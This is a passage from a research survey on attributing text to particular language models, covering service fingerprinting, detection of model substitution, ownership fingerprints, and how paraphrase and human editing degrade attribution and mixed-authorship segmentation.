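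Estimating probabilities from 1,000 samples per token worked almost as well as using exact probabilities on short stories, but not on Wikipedia passages. There, with false positives held to 1%, the share of Llama 3 texts that the test detected fell from 87% with exact probabilities to 50% with estimates, and the share for Qwen 32B fell from 52% to 24%. The method also needs many samples. A 400-word statement has about 500 tokens, so checking it against one model would take half a million.

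### Asking a service which model it runs

A tester who can query a service can collect more than one text. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used 96 requests that each ask for a single word, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Models tend to agree on the most common answers, but each model departs from the consensus in consistent ways. A model that answers "petrichor" when most others answer "lavender" will probably give that answer again.

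Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. To identify a service, the method compares its answers with every model's record. Each answer adds this amount to a model's score:

ln [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer, N is the number of its recorded answers to the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. The 0.1 ensures that one unfamiliar answer doesn't rule a model out. Suppose N is 6 and V is 20. The fraction is 5.1/8, or 0.64, for a model that answered "petrichor" five times, and 0.1/8, or 0.0125, for a model that never did. A single "petrichor" therefore favours the first model by 51 to 1. The method picks the model with the highest total over all the questions.

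The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from ten answers, 92.5% from 40 and 98.4% from all 96, compared with 1.1% for guessing. It also identified all ten models that Parikh queried under code names through a second hosting company.

Operators often put their own instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's message, and these change the answers. With 31 questions asked twice, accuracy for 14 models was 98% without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a prompt that gave the model a name and a persona.

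Parikh then checked 96 endpoints (points of access to a model at a particular host) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. The endpoints claimed to serve 13 open-weight models, and the answers matched the claim for 92 of them. The other four show how many things a mismatch can mean:

- An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was really serving Google's Gemma 4. It usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and its bills matched Gemma's token counts on every message. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts.
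- An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. So did other hosts' copies of K2.5 when Parikh turned off their step-by-step reasoning, so the likely cause is a setting. The answers can't rule out that the host was serving K2 itself.
- The endpoints sold as Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash matched different models on different days, and Parikh left both cases unresolved.

This method is closed-set, meaning it chooses only among a fixed list of models, and Parikh did not test a rule for abstaining. A host that knows the test questions could also cheat by sending them to the model it claims to run and all other queries to a cheaper one.

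### When an honest service fails the test

Another approach is to collect answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the claimed model, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Parikh reports that one such method, Model Equality Testing, found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models differed from Meta's published weights. Such a result does not identify what differs.

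*CertClaim* (2026) explains that this leads to false accusations because the tests compare the service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration, so an honest operator who changes a setting looks like one who has swapped the model. According to Parikh's summary of *AgentProv* (2026), adding a system prompt made Model Equality Testing reject 67% of honest models, and a rival rank-based test rejected 53%.

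Indirect clues can also mislead. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt reveals its model family. The method worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it, but half of the new endpoint pairs gave no usable measurement, and among the rest it detected only half of the true relationships. Models from one family can use different tokenizers, and unrelated models can share one. In the Maverick case, the token counts were convincing because they agreed with the one-word answers and the name the endpoint gave.

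Substitution seems to be common in less regulated parts of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints they tested at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. They treat a lower score as evidence that the service differs from the official one, and suspect substitution only if the fingerprint also matches a specific other model. They write that even a match supports, but does not prove, a claim about which model is behind a service.

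Some operators may swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by scoring each reply under the claimed model, much as the likelihood tests score a text. It measures how many standard deviations a reply's surprisal is above that of a typical reply. A legitimate change of settings shifts the whole batch of replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The method needs a batch because a single reply can't reveal partial substitution.

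### Fingerprints that survive retraining

Developers of open-weight models have a related problem. Someone may retrain a released model and offer it under a new name. The developer then wants to know whether the suspect model descends from theirs.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, distinguish intrinsic fingerprints, which arise unintentionally during training, from invasive ones, which the developer adds by altering the model. Only intrinsic fingerprints can help identify a model that is already public. The methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods require the suspect model's parameters or internal activity, black-box methods require only its answers, and gray-box methods require its answers and token probabilities.

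LLMPrint, the method of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, reads an intrinsic fingerprint in four steps:

1. The developer picks a random pair of tokens and writes the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary".
2. An optimisation program adds a string of tokens to the instruction and adjusts it until the base model slightly prefers one of the pair as its first token, and prefers both to everything else. An unrelated model has no particular reason to share such a narrow preference.
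3. The developer repeats this for about 300 pairs, which gives a list of 300 preferences.
4. The developer sends the same prompts to the suspect and counts how many preferences agree. The cut-off comes from the agreement that unrelated models reach by chance.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The suspect models were 463 that third parties had trained further and 230 that they had quantized, storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. With access to token probabilities, LLMPrint identified between 87.5% and 96.7% of a base model's descendants and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of unrelated models. With only the models' answers, it identified between 81.2% and 98.4% and wrongly flagged at most 1.5%. Most of the descendants it missed had lost much of their general ability in retraining.

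Finding the 300 prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics processor and required full access to the base model. The black-box check sends each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries. Someone who has the prompts and token pairs can remove the fingerprint by training the model further.

Results are much weaker with fewer queries and more varied suspects. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 149 models, including merged and distilled ones and some with altered system prompts, and allowed 200 queries per model. With false positives held to 1%, a white-box method recognised 63.4% of related pairs, while the best black-box method, the paper's own, recognised 36.6%. The black-box method replaces words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measures how the answers change. Shao and colleagues argue that these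 changes carry more information about the parameters than the answers themselves do. LLMPrint wasn't in this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the number of queries.

Implanted fingerprints can be more reliable because the developer chooses the signal. Many consist of a secret question and a fixed answer that the model has learned to give. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSE, a method that instead trains a model to end its answers in one field, such as mathematics, with sentences built on secret patterns of meaning. The words can vary as long as the relations between the concepts stay the same.

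To check a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 ordinary questions in that field and counts the answers that fit a pattern. The developer estimates that at most about 3% of answers from models without the fingerprint would fit one. Sun, Chen and their colleagues require more than 22 matches, which keeps the chance of a false claim at or below one in 1,000. In their tests, PROSE verified the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and condition, and detected it in none of the models without it.

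The fingerprint also passed to student models trained on a fingerprinted model's answers, even when only 5% of those answers came from the chosen field. This helps a developer prove copying, but it makes attribution harder, as inherited style does, because a positive result shows only that the model is the fingerprinted one or a descendant of it.

### Why a fingerprint can't connect a service to an edited text

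All these fingerprints depend on answers that the tester requests. A press statement contains no such answers, such as a reply to "Name a smell" or the first token generated after an optimised prompt. PROSE needs more than 22 matches from 100 answers, and one document could supply only one match. Watermarks work differently and are present in ordinary output.

Suppose a tester sends all 96 questions to the service that the press office uses, and the answers match model A. This is good evidence that the service was running A on the day of the test. It isn't evidence that the officer used the service for this statement, or that the wording is still A's. The officer could have drafted the text elsewhere, and in the example model B polished it afterwards. The result would be the same even if the officer had rewritten every sentence, because the test covers only the service's answers, not the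 statement.

The check can still narrow the search. If the officer's account history shows that the draft came from this service, a tester who knows which model the service runs can use that model's probabilities in a likelihood test. But the match has to hold for the request that produced the draft. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten ordinary requests to OpenRouter for Llama 4 Maverick returned the token counts of the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4. A user who asked for Maverick that day could not tell from the model's name which of the two had written the reply.

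## What paraphrase and partial rewriting do to text attribution

A check on a service can't show what happens to a text after the service produces it, so anyone attributing an edited text has to work from the wording that is left. Accuracy depends partly on how much the editing changed the wording, and even more on whether the classifier was trained on texts edited in the same way.

### When the classifier has seen the same kind of edit

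Modarres and colleagues gave 799 prompts to eight models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and then altered the answers. GPT-4o mini paraphrased about a third of the sentences in one version and the whole answer in another. A simple program also made "stripped" versions by cutting up to 15 words from each end and removing all formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

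Accuracy was measured on each version with four groups of features: behavioural (length, layout, punctuation and repetition), stylometric (grammar and vocabulary variety), lexical (TF-IDF weights for words and short character sequences) and semantic (embeddings). Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | All combined |
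|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Stripped only | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Different edits weaken different signals. Stripping removes about two-thirds of the behavioural features' advantage over guessing. Paraphrasing barely affects them, partly because GPT-4o mini was told to keep the paragraphs and lists and to stay within about 15% of the original length. A less careful rewriter would probably weaken them more. Paraphrasing weakens the lexical features most, by about 12 percentage points, but they remain the best single group.

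Accuracy with the semantic features falls by 15 points when the program strips punctuation and layout from a text, although this changes little of the meaning. Embeddings evidently record these as well as content, so accuracy with "semantic" features does not prove that a model can be identified by its ideas.

Paraphrasing alone lowers accuracy with the combined features by 9.5 points, stripping alone by 14.4, and the two together by 25.5. Since the losses roughly add up, the two kinds of edit seem to remove different information. When Modarres and colleagues repeated the experiment in Persian and Chinese, accuracy on fully paraphrased and stripped answers was about 67% in both languages, higher than in English.

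These figures come from favourable conditions. Modarres and colleagues recomputed the features for every version of the text and appear to have trained and tested each classifier on the same version. To reproduce these conditions, an investigator would have to know how someone had edited the text and edit hundreds of answers from each candidate model in the same way. Testing on prompts from a collection that the classifier had not trained on was a smaller problem, lowering accuracy on fully paraphrased and stripped answers from 55.9% to 51.1%.

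### Related models and short extracts

Modarres and colleagues also tested pairs of related models, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy with all features combined. In the last three rows, the smaller model was distilled from the larger one.

| Pair of models | Original | Fully paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 62.1% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
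| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 70.7% | 62.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

After another model rewrote the text, attribution between two sizes of Llama 3.1 was little better than chance. Teacher and student models were easier to tell apart, even though the students were distilled from the teachers. Results vary so much between pairs that those for one model family are a poor guide to another.

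Modarres and colleagues tested the most closely related models in their study, LoRA fine-tunes and their base models, only on original answers. Lexical features separated a fine-tune from its base about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over fine-tunes of different strengths. If rewriting lowers these figures as it did for the Llama pairs, an edited text could rarely support a claim about which private fine-tune produced it.

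Attribution is also less accurate on short extracts. Modarres and colleagues took answers of at least 400 words from the eight families, paraphrased and stripped them, and tested the classifier on both the full answers and extracts. Accuracy was about 50% on the full answers, about 22% on 50 words from the beginning or the middle, and 27% on the last 50 words. Guessing would give 12.5%.

Accuracy also kept rising as the extracts got longer, whereas Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on unedited text levelled off at about 200 words. The two studies used different classifiers, but the contrast suggests that an edited text has to be longer to provide the same evidence, so a single paragraph quoted from an edited statement would provide very little.

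### When the edit is new to the classifier

In a real case, the text may have been edited in a way the classifier's makers never saw. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this with texts about financial risk that seven models, three of them versions of Qwen, had written from similar prompts. Armstrong trained the classifiers only on original texts, then tested them on texts that another model had rewritten in one of four ways.

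Round-trip translation turns a text into another language and back. A model from outside the source model's family wrote the paraphrases. For style transfer, the rewriting model imitated the risk sections of American companies' annual reports to regulators. In the remaining condition, the rewriting model tried to make the source harder to identify, without access to the classifier. The table shows the accuracy of a word-frequency classifier and a neural network. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

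| Version of the text | Word frequencies | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 9.4% |
| Rewrite meant to obscure the source | 46.9% | 48.9% |

The neural network did worse than guessing on style-transferred texts. If the rewriting had only removed evidence, the network would still have been right about one time in seven, so the rewriting must have left features that pointed to the wrong models.

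Rewriting hardly affected AI detection. A separate classifier that only had to distinguish AI texts from human ones had an AUROC above 0.9999 for every kind of rewriting. It might not work as well elsewhere, because the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the AI texts were summaries, so the classifier could have learned to separate two kinds of document. A language model also did all the rewriting, so every rewritten text was still AI text. Still, the contrast with attribution shows that being confident AI was involved doesn't justify being equally confident about which model was used.

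### Why some studies report much higher accuracy

Armstrong's 53.1% for paraphrases seems to conflict with the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues reported, but they had trained their classifier on paraphrases.

Suppose model A often writes "certainly" and model B often writes "of course". A paraphraser changes every "certainly" to "of course", and every "of course" to "naturally". A's paraphrases now contain "of course" and B's contain "naturally", so a classifier trained on paraphrases can learn to tell them apart. A classifier trained on the originals has learned that "of course" is a sign of B, so it will attribute A's paraphrases to B.

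Armstrong tested both kinds of training with a third classifier, which used short sequences of characters. In one set-up, Armstrong trained it only on original texts. In another, the training texts included examples of all four kinds of rewriting. Armstrong also left out one kind at a time, training the classifier on the other three and testing how well it attributed texts rewritten in the omitted way.

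| Rewriting in the test | Trained on originals only | Trained on all four kinds | Trained on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewrite meant to obscure the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The rewritten text therefore still contained the information needed to identify its source. The classifier trained on originals couldn't use that information because it had learned to rely on other features.

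Accuracy on style transfer was 99.3% when the classifier had trained on examples of it, but 83.4% when it had trained only on the other three kinds of rewriting. That is still far better than 49.0%, so training on some kinds of rewriting helps with others. However, all four kinds came from the same experimental set-up and the same narrow subject, and Armstrong warns that the results don't show how the classifier would handle a new class of edit.

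Modarres and colleagues obtained 71.9% for fully paraphrased answers, lower than the other two studies, even though all three classifiers had apparently trained on paraphrases. The amount of training data may explain much of the gap. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training answers per model and eight candidates. Sun and colleagues had 10,000 per model and five candidates, and they used a neural network rather than logistic regression. Armstrong's collection had 16,384 texts per model, all on one subject.

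For an investigator who doesn't know how someone edited a text, results from classifiers trained on the original texts are the safer guide. Trained this way, Armstrong's three classifiers correctly attributed 51% to 55% of paraphrased texts and 9% to 49% of style-transferred ones. Those tests covered seven candidates and one subject, and accuracy would probably be lower with more candidates.

### Whether a classifier can recognise that it doesn't know

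Low accuracy would matter less if a classifier withheld a name when editing had removed the evidence. Armstrong tested a standard method of abstaining, called split conformal prediction, with eight possible labels: the seven models and "human". It works in three steps:

1. The tester takes texts of known origin that were not part of the training data, and the classifier gives each of the eight labels a probability for every text.
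2. The tester finds the cut-off that the correct label's probability reaches in 95% of these texts.
3. For a new text, the method lists every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the list contains exactly one label, that is the answer. If it is empty or contains several, the method abstains.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.40. If the classifier gives model A 0.75 and no other label more than 0.15, the method attributes the text to A. If it gives A 0.35, B 0.33 and C 0.32, no label reaches the cut-off and the method abstains.

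The method mathematically guarantees that the list will include the correct label for about 95% of new texts, as long as they come from the same distribution as the texts used to set the cut-off. The guarantee doesn't cover rewritten texts, because they come from a different distribution.

| Version of the text | One correct label | One wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 0.4% | 5% |
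| Round-trip translation | 72% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | 6% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Style transfer | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| Rewrite meant to obscure the source | 4% | 0.3% | 96% |

On paraphrased texts, the method avoided almost all errors by abstaining, but it gave an answer for only about one text in 17. It gave a single wrong label to 41% of style-transferred texts, and about three-quarters of its answers on these texts were wrong. For one of the seven models, it gave a single wrong label to 86% of the style-transferred texts.

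Some of these wrong labels may have been "human", since the rewriting model was imitating human company reports. Those would be missed attributions rather than false ones, but Armstrong doesn't report how many errors were of each kind. In either case, the method failed to abstain because it abstains only when no label looks much more probable than the others. Style transfer often made the classifier confident in the wrong label, whereas paraphrasing mostly made it unsure.

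Armstrong tested separately whether a classifier could recognise when a text came from a model outside its training data. For five such models, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99. When Armstrong instead removed one of the original seven models from training, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model. Neither experiment measures how much harder attribution becomes when a text has been edited and also comes from a model outside the training data.

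### When the model is only the editor

So far, the correct answer has been the model that wrote the first draft, but attribution can also mean naming a model that reworked or extended someone else's text. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) tests both situations with news articles and seven open-weight models. In one test, each model rewrote an article it had generated, and in the other, it revised or continued an article written by a person.

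Ko and colleagues ran their method, ATLAS, on these tests. It identified the right model for 99.8% of unaltered articles, 98.8% of articles that a model had rewritten itself, and 41.9% of the mixed human and AI articles. Sun and colleagues' method scored 89.9%, 79.5% and 28.6%.

The 98.8% figure is consistent with Armstrong's results. When a model rewrites its own text, the new wording comes from the model that the classifier is supposed to name, whereas in Armstrong's experiment it came from a different model.

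The low figure for mixed articles, 41.9%, has at least two possible causes. An article revised by a model may keep much of the journalist's wording, and an article continued by a model contains a whole passage that the model didn't write. La Cava and Tagarelli's test combines both cases, so it doesn't show which is harder to attribute.

Modarres and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared tasks. They trained a classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, with 40 prompts for each of five tasks. It identified the right model for 84.7% of explanations, 95.3% of arguments and advice, and 87.8% of stories, but for only 35.9% of rewrites of a supplied passage and 39.4% of texts that combined four supplied notes. The last two tasks fix most of the content and structure in advance, which leaves a model fewer choices that could identify it.

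Accuracy varied widely around this average. The classifier identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewritten passages, but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's and Qwen3 32B's, which is no better than guessing. Each percentage is based on only 40 texts.

Knowing the prompt can make attribution more accurate. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted this average from each answer's embedding, which removes what the answers have in common. For rewritten passages, this raised the accuracy of embedding-based attribution from 30.3% to 48.8%. The method requires the original passage, the exact instruction and an answer from every candidate model, which an investigator would rarely have.

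Shan and colleagues' findings suggest another reason why a classifier trained on generated text might fail to recognise a model that edited a text. Across eight models, AI-generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human texts. When an AI edited a human text, the variety rose only slightly and the entropy fell. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density (the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs), which contributed little to recognising generated text. The study compared AI with human writing rather than one model with another, but a classifier that has learned how models generate text may rely on the wrong features when they have only edited it.

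In the press statement example, model B could therefore be hard to identify even though it changed words in every sentence. The officer gave B a finished text to polish, so the content and structure were already fixed.

### What is known about edits by people

Language models or simple programs did all the rewriting in these experiments. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations can't represent the full range of human editing. Studies of human editing exist, but the main ones examine whether the result still looks like AI text rather than which model wrote the draft.

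*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of professional edits. For it, 25 experienced editors revised 2,187 drafts by ten open-weight models, correcting facts, removing repetition and improving the style. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each draft, but the editors changed about 70% on average, partly because they often found it easier to rewrite whole sections.

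Artemova and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors could separate these texts from human writing. The AUROC of Binoculars, one of the better detectors, was 0.84 for unedited drafts and 0.61 for professionally edited ones. The AUROC of a simpler detector based on token probabilities fell less, from 0.88 to 0.78. The amount of editing doesn't explain the drop for Binoculars, because its AUROC was still 0.80 after Llama 3.1 70B edited the same drafts and changed about 80% of the text. A model's edits replace AI wording with other AI wording, whereas a person's edits make the text less like AI writing.

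Artemova and colleagues list only two earlier collections of AI drafts edited by humans, MixSet and LAMP, which contain about 1,200 and 1,000 such texts. Neither was built to identify the model that wrote the draft. *Triospect* (2026) added 250 AI texts in which five annotators had changed more than half of the content, to test detection. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in Russian, cites a 2024 study by Richburg and colleagues in which authorship attribution was less accurate on jointly written texts than on purely human ones. That result doesn't show how often a classifier can identify the model behind a draft that a person has edited.

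There is better evidence on whether a draft's style survives editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for tasks such as wedding vows and letters of apology, and write other texts without help. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings designed to capture an author's style, and reported differences in standard deviations.

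Editing made the drafts 0.55 standard deviations more similar to the participants' own writing and 0.41 less similar to AI text. The edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing. The participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated the edited drafts just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone. Part of the gap may exist because each participant's edited and unassisted texts were for different tasks.

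The edited drafts also resembled one another more than they resembled their editors' unassisted writing, which means some trace of the original drafts survived editing by many different people. But o4-mini wrote every original draft, so the experiment can't show whether this trace would distinguish o4-mini from Claude or Gemini, or only marks the texts as AI writing.

Human editing may affect attribution differently from paraphrasing. A person who rewrites a few sentences leaves the others as the model wrote them, so those sentences keep their full signal. But people edit differently. Baumler and colleagues found that editing moved each draft closer to that participant's own style than to other participants' styles. Training a classifier on paraphrases works because one model rewrites every text with similar habits, which the classifier can learn. Training it on edits by 25 professionals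 might not help much with another professional's edits.

For the press statement, the nearest measured result is the 77.9% accuracy that Modarres and colleagues obtained after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased a third of the sentences. The officer also rewrote a third of the draft, but in their own words. No classifier had trained on that officer's edits, and model B then polished the whole text. Each of these differences could lower the accuracy, but no one has measured by how much.

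Researchers could close part of the gap cheaply. Each edited text in Beemo has a known source model, so they could train a classifier on original answers from the ten models and measure how often it identifies the right one after editing. Artemova and colleagues list attribution among their plans for future work. This test would be hard, because the ten models include three sizes of Llama 2 and two other models built on Llama 2. Training a classifier on human edits would cost far more. The editing for Triospect cost about $2,000, or $8 per text. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 training texts per model, and editing that many for each of five models would cost about $400,000 at the same price.

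## Separating the contributions in a text of mixed authorship

A method that gives one answer for a whole document works badly when the document has several authors. An investigator would do better to separate the contributions first and then attribute each one. Researchers have tried to find where the author changes, to estimate how heavily an AI edited a text, and to distinguish who supplied the content from who chose the words. Nearly all of this work separates human from AI writing without identifying which AI was involved.

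### Finding where the author changes

The simplest approach is to run an AI detector on each sentence, but scores for text that short are unreliable. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, treat the sentence scores as a series and look for the points where their average shifts.

Suppose a person wrote the first six sentences of a text and a model wrote the last four. A detector gives them these invented scores, where a higher score means that the sentence looks more like AI writing:

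| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.55, the detector would label sentence 4 as AI and sentence 8 as human, and so report five changes of author instead of one. Change-point detection instead tries every possible split and computes

√[L × R / (L + R)] × |average score on the left − average score on the right|

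Here L and R are the numbers of sentences on each side. The square root gives more weight to a difference between two long passages than to the same difference between a long passage and a short one. A split after sentence 6 gives averages of 0.3 and 0.8, so the result is √2.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. The next best split, after sentence 8, gives 0.63. If the program accepts only results above 0.70, it puts a boundary after sentence 6. It then searches each side in the same way, finds no result above 0.24, and stops. It scores each passage as a whole and labels the higher-scoring one as AI.

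For texts with several boundaries, the program searches many random stretches of the text and starts with the narrowest one that contains a clear shift, because a narrow stretch is unlikely to contain two boundaries. A weighted version gives long sentences more influence because their scores are more reliable.

Li, Zhu and their colleagues tested this on 100 human documents from each of three collections. LLMs including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 rewrote part of each document, leaving one boundary between human and LLM text at a random point. The table gives the WindowDiff error, which is zero for a perfect result. WindowDiff slides a window along the text and compares the number of predicted boundaries inside it with the true number.

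| Method | WikiQA | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change-point detection | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Classifying each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking the LLM that rewrote the text | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TextTiling | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

TextTiling, an older program that divides texts by topic, found no boundaries in any of these documents, so its error is the same as that of a program that never reports a change of author. Change-point detection did much better on news but barely better on stories, where it reported an average of 2.6 boundaries too many.

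Li, Zhu and their colleagues also used CoAuthor, a collection of stories and essays that people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3. The error on CoAuthor was 0.36, and the weighted method missed an average of 2.7 boundaries per document.

Short passages are a basic problem for this approach. Li, Zhu and their colleagues prove that the unweighted method will probably find the right number of boundaries if

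(average AI score − average human score)² × length of shortest passage ≥ c × σ² × ln(N/δ)

Here σ² measures how noisy the scores are, N is the number of sentences, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and c is a constant. Because the difference in scores is squared, a detector that separates human from AI writing half as well needs passages four times as long. They also prove that no method using the same sentence scores can locate a boundary much more precisely in the worst case, so any large improvement would have to come from better scores.

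The ten-sentence example shows how the program can miss a short passage. Suppose a single AI sentence scores 0.8 and the human sentences around it average 0.3. With only one sentence on one side of the split, the square root is always below 1, so the result is below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.70, the program would miss the sentence however much human text surrounded it. A lower threshold would catch it, but the program would also mistake more of the ordinary variation between sentences for boundaries.

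### Scoring every token

People often change only part of a sentence, and a method that gives each sentence one label can't show this. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, score individual tokens instead. One token's score is even noisier than a sentence's, so they replace it with a weighted average of that score and those of the surrounding tokens. If the average extends two tokens in each direction, the five weights are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

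This averaging works well in the middle of a long passage but badly for a short insertion. If a person changed one word in an AI passage, the AI tokens around it supply two-thirds of its average, so the word will probably look like AI writing too. A wider window reduces noise but hides longer insertions as well. Lu and colleagues therefore give each token the widest window whose result is statistically compatible with the results of all narrower windows.

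One study measured the effect of frequent switching between human and AI text by dividing human texts into blocks and having Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, replace the end of each block with its own continuation. The table gives the median AUROC for telling AI tokens from human ones within a document.

| Kind of text | Blocks of 2 sentences | Blocks of 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.95 |
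| News | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Essays | 0.68 | 0.74 |

When Lu and colleagues mixed human writing with text by newer models, in blocks of four sentences, their method had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.89. On 1,445 real documents from CoAuthor, its AUROC was only 0.77, still higher than that of the six other methods they tried. One of those, a neural network trained on artificial mixtures with labelled tokens, scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Good results on artificial mixtures are therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on real co-writing.

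Lu and colleagues also tried their method on the abstract of a well-known research paper, keeping the first half and having GPT-5 write the rest. The method labelled 204 of 216 tokens correctly, and all 12 errors were human-written tokens labelled as AI. But this text changed author only once, while the co-written texts that Dycke and colleagues logged changed author about once every 20 words.

The press statement has both long and short contributions. Suppose the 133 words that the officer rewrote form a single block, and human words score 0.3 on average and AI words 0.8, as in the ten-sentence example. Before model B polishes the statement, the average scores of the officer's block and model A's text differ by 0.5. B then replaces a fifth of the words, which raises the block's average to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The difference falls to 0.4, and the shortest passage the method can reliably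 find becomes about 56% longer.

The officer's block might still be long enough to find, but B's contribution would not be visible because its replacements are scattered through the text. Even if they formed a block, a score that separates human from AI writing would not tell B's writing from A's.

### Measuring how much an AI edited

When a model has polished a person's sentence, the sentence has two authors, and there may be no boundary between their contributions. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the amount of AI editing in the text as a whole. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector.

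They trained EditLens in four steps:

1. They collected human texts from before the release of LLMs in 2022, including reviews, news and creative writing.
2. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts, following instructions from a list of 303, such as "Make this more formal". The models also wrote new texts of their own to serve as examples of fully AI writing.
3. The researchers computed embeddings of each original and its edited version, and measured the distance between them. A distance of 0.03 or less counted as no AI editing (a score of 0), and a distance of 0.15 or more counted as fully AI (a score of 1). Between those limits, the score was (distance − 0.03) / 0.12, so a distance of 0.06 gave 0.25.
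4. A language model learned to predict this score from the edited text alone.

The last step makes the method practical, because an investigator rarely has the original. To check whether the distances matched human judgement, Thai and colleagues asked three people which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

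Thai and colleagues also chose cut-offs to sort texts into categories by score. They report results as F1, which combines the share of a category's texts that the method finds with the share of the texts it assigns to that category that belong there. Their main figures are 94.7% for two categories and 90.4% for three (human, AI-edited and AI-generated). The two-category result varied slightly, from 95.4% when edited texts counted as AI to 94.1% when they counted as human. Among the three categories, AI-edited text was the hardest to identify, at 86.8%. The three-category figure fell to 86.6% on emails, a kind of text that was not in the training data, and to 85.0% on texts by an unfamiliar model, Llama 3.3 70B.

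Those figures are much better than the 72.7% that GPTZero, another commercial detector, achieved with three categories. EditLens also distinguishes degrees of editing better than Pangram's standard detector, which scores most texts near 0 or 1. On a separate set of texts that AI had polished to different degrees, EditLens's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of changed text, compared with 0.62 for the standard detector.

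The score is less informative about how the text was produced. One AI edit raised the score of a human text by an average of 0.38, but lowered the score of an AI text by only 0.05. Human editing lowered the score of drafts from Beemo, the collection of professional edits, by an average of 0.33, and the score fell for 89% of documents.

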